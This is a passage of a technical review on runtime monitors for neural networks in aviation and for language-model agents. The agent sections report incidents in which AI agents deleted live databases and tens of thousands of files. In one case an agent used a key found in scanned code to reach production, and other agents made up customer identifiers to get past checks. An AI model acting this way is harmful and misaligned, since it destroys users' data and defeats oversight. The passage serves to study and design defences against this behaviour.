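simpler controller properties + filter verified + simpler vehicle properties → aircraft safe.

The team reviewed the handbook's sections on system safety and on computer systems and software, and found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the listed methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of how the software might contribute to hazards, and 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the integrated system.

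For these two, the team wrote assurance arguments, which break a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The main claim is that the filter passes on only commands that keep the aircraft within its safety constraints, now and later. This depends on control barrier functions, the formulas that tell the filter how fast the safety margin may shrink. To show that these are correct, the applicant would need, among other things:

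- a specification of each constraint, signed off by the authority
- models of the vehicle, checked against more detailed simulations
- limits on outside disturbances such as wind
- documented delays in the control system
- a mathematical derivation, reviewed by experts
- tests of unusual cases.

None of this evidence concerns the network's weights or training data. But for criterion 14.3.3, the argument covers only the hazards that the constraints rule out. For example, a filter that keeps the vehicle away from the obstacle ahead would provide no evidence about the risk of being hit from behind. The study also uses an abstract design rather than a particular aircraft, so it shows what an applicant could submit but not whether an authority would accept it. The U.S. Air Force has since issued an airworthiness advisory on AI and other complex functions, which focuses on the handbook's section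 on computer systems and software.

### The rules in late 2026

Aviation has a published standard for putting a monitor around a neural network, ASTM F3269-21, but no finished standard for developing the network itself. ASTM approved F3269-21 in July 2021 to replace the 2017 edition and still lists it as active. To comply, a designer derives requirements from the standard, writes them into the specification of the larger system and then verifies that the system meets them.

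The missing standard is a joint project of SAE International, which calls it ARP6983 or AS6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues) described it as forthcoming. Later that year, *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues) still described it as in development.

Christensen and colleagues explain that a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends the usual development process with separate phases for training a model, assuring the learning and verifying the result. Applicants have to put a limit on how much worse the model may do on new data, and show that it behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions. Statistical testing alone is not enough. Schirmer and colleagues add that EASA's guidance also includes monitoring to mitigate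 risk, because the other measures can't remove all doubt.

ASTM lets designers use a component without any of the usual development evidence, provided the trusted parts contain its errors. EASA's concept paper, by contrast, seems to call for evidence about the network as well as a monitor. If that becomes the rule, a good monitor would reduce the work needed on the camera network but not eliminate it.

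The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its AI roadmap in 2024, which sets a direction but is not a way to get a system approved. The agency has also begun to use AI itself, in an airspace management system it introduced in September 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues report that human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. They also write that aviation guidance "now requires" independent checks on learned components, but they describe the regulators' documents as concept papers and roadmaps, so "recommends" would be more accurate.

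According to the trade publication The Air Current, early certification efforts concentrate on frozen networks, which no longer learn once they are in the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues find that even for these networks, conventional methods have proved workable only up to level C and only for a few applications, such as a classifier for runway signs. In the version of this classifier Torens and colleagues describe, a level C monitor supervises two dissimilar components that each meet only level D.

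Christensen and colleagues propose a stricter design for cases where engineers know the right answer for every input. Their collision-avoidance networks compress large tables of correct advice. Before deployment, the team runs a network on every entry in its table and stores the entries it gets wrong in a list. In operation, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the entries, and the list corrected the rest. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, so inputs between them need a separate argument. Nobody can write such a table for the vehicle's camera, because it would need the correct distance for every possible image.

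## Runtime assurance around language models

Developers also cannot write a table of correct answers for a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, because people can ask it for anything. They now run these models as agents. The model proposes an action, such as a robot movement or a computer command. A program carries out the action, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one.

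Wan and colleagues include language-model planners among the components their theorem covers, so an agent can be the primary component. But the theorem requires that the monitor can observe the relevant state, that someone has defined which actions are viable, and that a recovery function exists. Engineers can often meet these requirements in a robot with what they already have, but in a computer system they mostly have to develop something new.

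### Plans that end in motion

Suppose a passenger tells the vehicle to pull up behind the white van, and a language model turns this into a stopping point and a speed. The vehicle still carries out the plan through the throttle and brakes, so the monitor can compare the radar distance with the stopping distance as before. Zheng and colleagues recommend this arrangement. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, would help describe the surroundings and draft plans, but a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller could override those plans. This is a research agenda rather than a tested system.

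Grosvenor and colleagues have built something similar for engineering and space operations. Their language model only translates what people want into a formal request. A rules engine can veto any consequential action, and a validated physics simulation makes the final decision. On 100 aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of airflow simulations that converged rose from under 1% to 74%. This suggests the arrangement can be useful, but it doesn't measure missed or false alarms.

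A motion monitor catches only harm that shows up in the motion, so it can miss a household robot pouring water onto a laptop if the arm moves normally. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) handles such cases with rules that have a trigger, a check and a response. Before the robot pours, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. Because the list names what is permitted, an object nobody thought of may cause a false alarm but not a missed hazard. The rule would still allow the robot to pour if it mistook the laptop for a houseplant.

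On a benchmark of household tasks, the agent without rules carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The team wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's risks, so this result applies to hazards that someone had already listed.

Their driving rules prevented violations in all eight test scenarios, but they don't replace the stopping-distance check. One rule responds when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, at any speed, but the example vehicle needs 30 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

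### State that no sensor measures

The state of a computer system includes its files, its permissions and the operations in progress. A monitor can read much of this more precisely than a radar measures distance. But whether a change is harmful also depends on what the user wanted and which files matter to them, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

The monitor also has no shrinking distance to track, because a database is intact until the deletion starts. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a deletion that took nine seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that removed about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. An alarm after the first losses would come too late, so a gate has to check each command before it runs.

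Stopping a language model agent is also less helpful than stopping a vehicle. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, the safe controller in a physical system typically just halts it. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has switched the website over after copying half of them. If the gate halts the agent at that point, the other half of the customers have no account.

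Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate that acts before irreversible actions can enforce only safety properties, whose violations become certain after finitely many steps. It can't enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Once the payment has gone out, the gate can't take it back or make the agent send the confirmation, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it. Someone therefore has to supply a recovery function that can finish or undo the work. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that foundation-model systems typically lack verified fallbacks of this kind.

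### A proposed deletion

Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut storage costs, and the agent proposes to delete a database called `orders-old`.

| Source | What the monitor learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The command | A valid account wants to delete something called `orders-old` | What it contains, and whether the name is accurate |
| Backups | The latest copy is 15 hours old, and a test restore worked last week | Whether the latest copy would restore too |
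| Dependencies | A reporting service connected three days ago | Whether a yearly job also needs it |
| Authorisation | The account may delete databases, and the manager wanted lower costs | Whether the manager meant this database |

The deletion looks routine from the command alone. The connection three days ago is the first sign that the database may not be old.

Real cases suggest that each row matters. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In the case of the 48,000 files, the agent had instructions to change only a test copy, but it misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another. A gate therefore has to work out what a name points to. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a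 Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that found a key in the code it was scanning and used it to reach the live database. A valid key doesn't show that anyone approved its use, and the command might never have passed through a gate on the agent's usual tools, which is the bypass problem from the section on guarantees.

In the terms used for the vehicle, the system is recoverable as long as someone can restore the database, and a deletion is viable only if they could still do so afterwards. A gate could permit the deletion if a test restore of the latest backup has succeeded, the agent's credentials can't delete that backup, no service has connected to the database for 90 days, and a named person has approved deleting this particular database. Of these checks, the approval comes closest to measuring intent, though people sometimes approve requests without reading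 them.

If a condition fails, the recovery action might be to disconnect the database and keep its data for 30 days. Any service that still needs the database will then fail while the change is easy to reverse. But the reports stop while the database is disconnected, the company keeps paying for storage for the month, and a job that runs once a year may not fail until the data are gone.

Restoring data after a real deletion has stricter limits. With a 15-hour-old backup, the company loses 15 hours of orders. Copying back two terabytes at 200 megabytes per second takes almost three hours, and restoring a backup can't undo an email that a customer has already received. The agent must also be unable to delete the backup. In the case that gives Cross's article its title, the professor recovered the notes only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't delete them.

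The answers can also go out of date, since another service may start using the database between the check and the deletion. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a proposal for agents that manage cloud systems, ties each approval to a counter that advances whenever the system changes, so an approval for an earlier state is void. The counter serves the same purpose as the allowance for delay in the vehicle's switching threshold.

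### Rules that ordinary code can check

Most of the conditions in the example need no judgement, so ordinary code can check them and give the same answer every time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such gates on an airline customer-service benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final bookings were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

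The gates read the booking database and applied a written policy rule before each change. They raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. The gates helped because a forbidden change usually also made the task fail. They did not improve results on retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden requests.

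The gates differed greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, 40 of which were legitimate requests. When a deterministic rule is wrong, it is wrong in every similar case. The gates also let an action through if their own code crashes. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, but a gate that guards against irreversible deletions should block the action if its code fails.

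Rules for code agents seem to work about as well. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs that an agent tried to run on risky instructions. These counts exclude two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. A check took less than 3 milliseconds, compared with about 25 seconds for an average run of the agent.

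Some rules concern the order of actions, such as authenticating a customer before opening their records. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces such rules while the model is still writing its request, steering it towards a compliant one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that the system raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

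The value of full compliance depends on the quality of the rules. When a language model wrote the household rules for Wang and colleagues, the rules missed about 29% of the hazardous cases, and one rule banned all pouring. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which a model translated planning problems into a formal language. The translations were well-formed in 96% of cases but had the right meaning in only 25%.

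People make such mistakes too. One of He and Yu's sample requests has the condition "active-restores-exist", but the query that checks it counts backup volumes. An agent could empty the only volume without changing the count.

### When another model is the judge

Rules can't answer some questions, such as whether an email contains private information or whether a firewall change is out of proportion to the fault. Developers often use a second language model to answer them. A study by He and Yu compared several ways of checking changes to cloud systems, including deletions of the only usable backup.

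| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that read only the request | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent's own model | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel took a median of 1.45 seconds with two models and 4.12 seconds with seven, which is fast enough for a deletion but not for braking. The seven-model panel cost about two cents per decision.

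The comparison is weaker evidence for models than it looks, because the panel could read the state of the system, while the fixed rules saw only the request and its labels. He and Yu had sorted the scenarios into safe and unsafe with fixed tests on the full state, which two people then checked. So rules with access to the same state could have done very well on these scenarios. The models' advantage should lie in cases that nobody has written a test for, but the scenarios came from templates and contain few of those.

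The 0.3% figure also comes from 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times. Even if the panel had missed none of them, 120 independent cases would show only that the miss rate is below about 2.5%. When He and Yu simulated models that always fail together, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

If engineers build the gate correctly, no change takes effect without the panel's signed approval, and code can check this. However, the safety of an approved change can only be assessed statistically.

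Ray proves that no rule or combination of models can improve the trade-off between missed and false alarms beyond a limit set by the information they read. *G-CARB* (2026) shows that the earlier limit on indistinguishable states also applies to these gates. Better information can improve the trade-off, so for the database, a record of recent connections may well help more than a second model that reads the same command.

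Calibrating a judge also takes more examples than developers may have. Ray tuned 23 models to miss at most 5% of violations, and all of them blocked everything. This reflects the small sample more than the models, because a 5% limit needs about 20 violations for calibration, as in the taxiing tests by Sinha and colleagues, and only half of Ray's 35 were available at a time.

### Single actions and whole tasks

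A blocked agent usually tries something else, so error rates from recorded actions don't show how the whole system will behave. Ray therefore ran an agent 949 times with and without a gate, using planted text meant to divert it from its task. With a small model as judge, the share of successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls and task success fell from 25% to 18%. A larger judge blocked only 12% of calls, and its effect on attacks could have been chance. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. When Ray reran 389 tasks in matched pairs, with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five succeeded only with it.

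In one study of customer-service agents reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, partly because agents made up customer identifiers to get past a check. The reviewers rate most of the evidence in this field as very uncertain, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. But it fits a general weakness of these systems, which is that their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

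Harm can also build up over separate runs. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that a monitor which sees one run at a time can't detect harm spread over several runs if each looks harmless, whereas an outer monitor with evidence from all of them can. For example, an agent might delete old backups on Monday and the database on Thursday. A gate that reads only the commands would classify both as routine clean-ups. A gate that requires a working restore before the database is deleted would block the second deletion, even with no record of the first.
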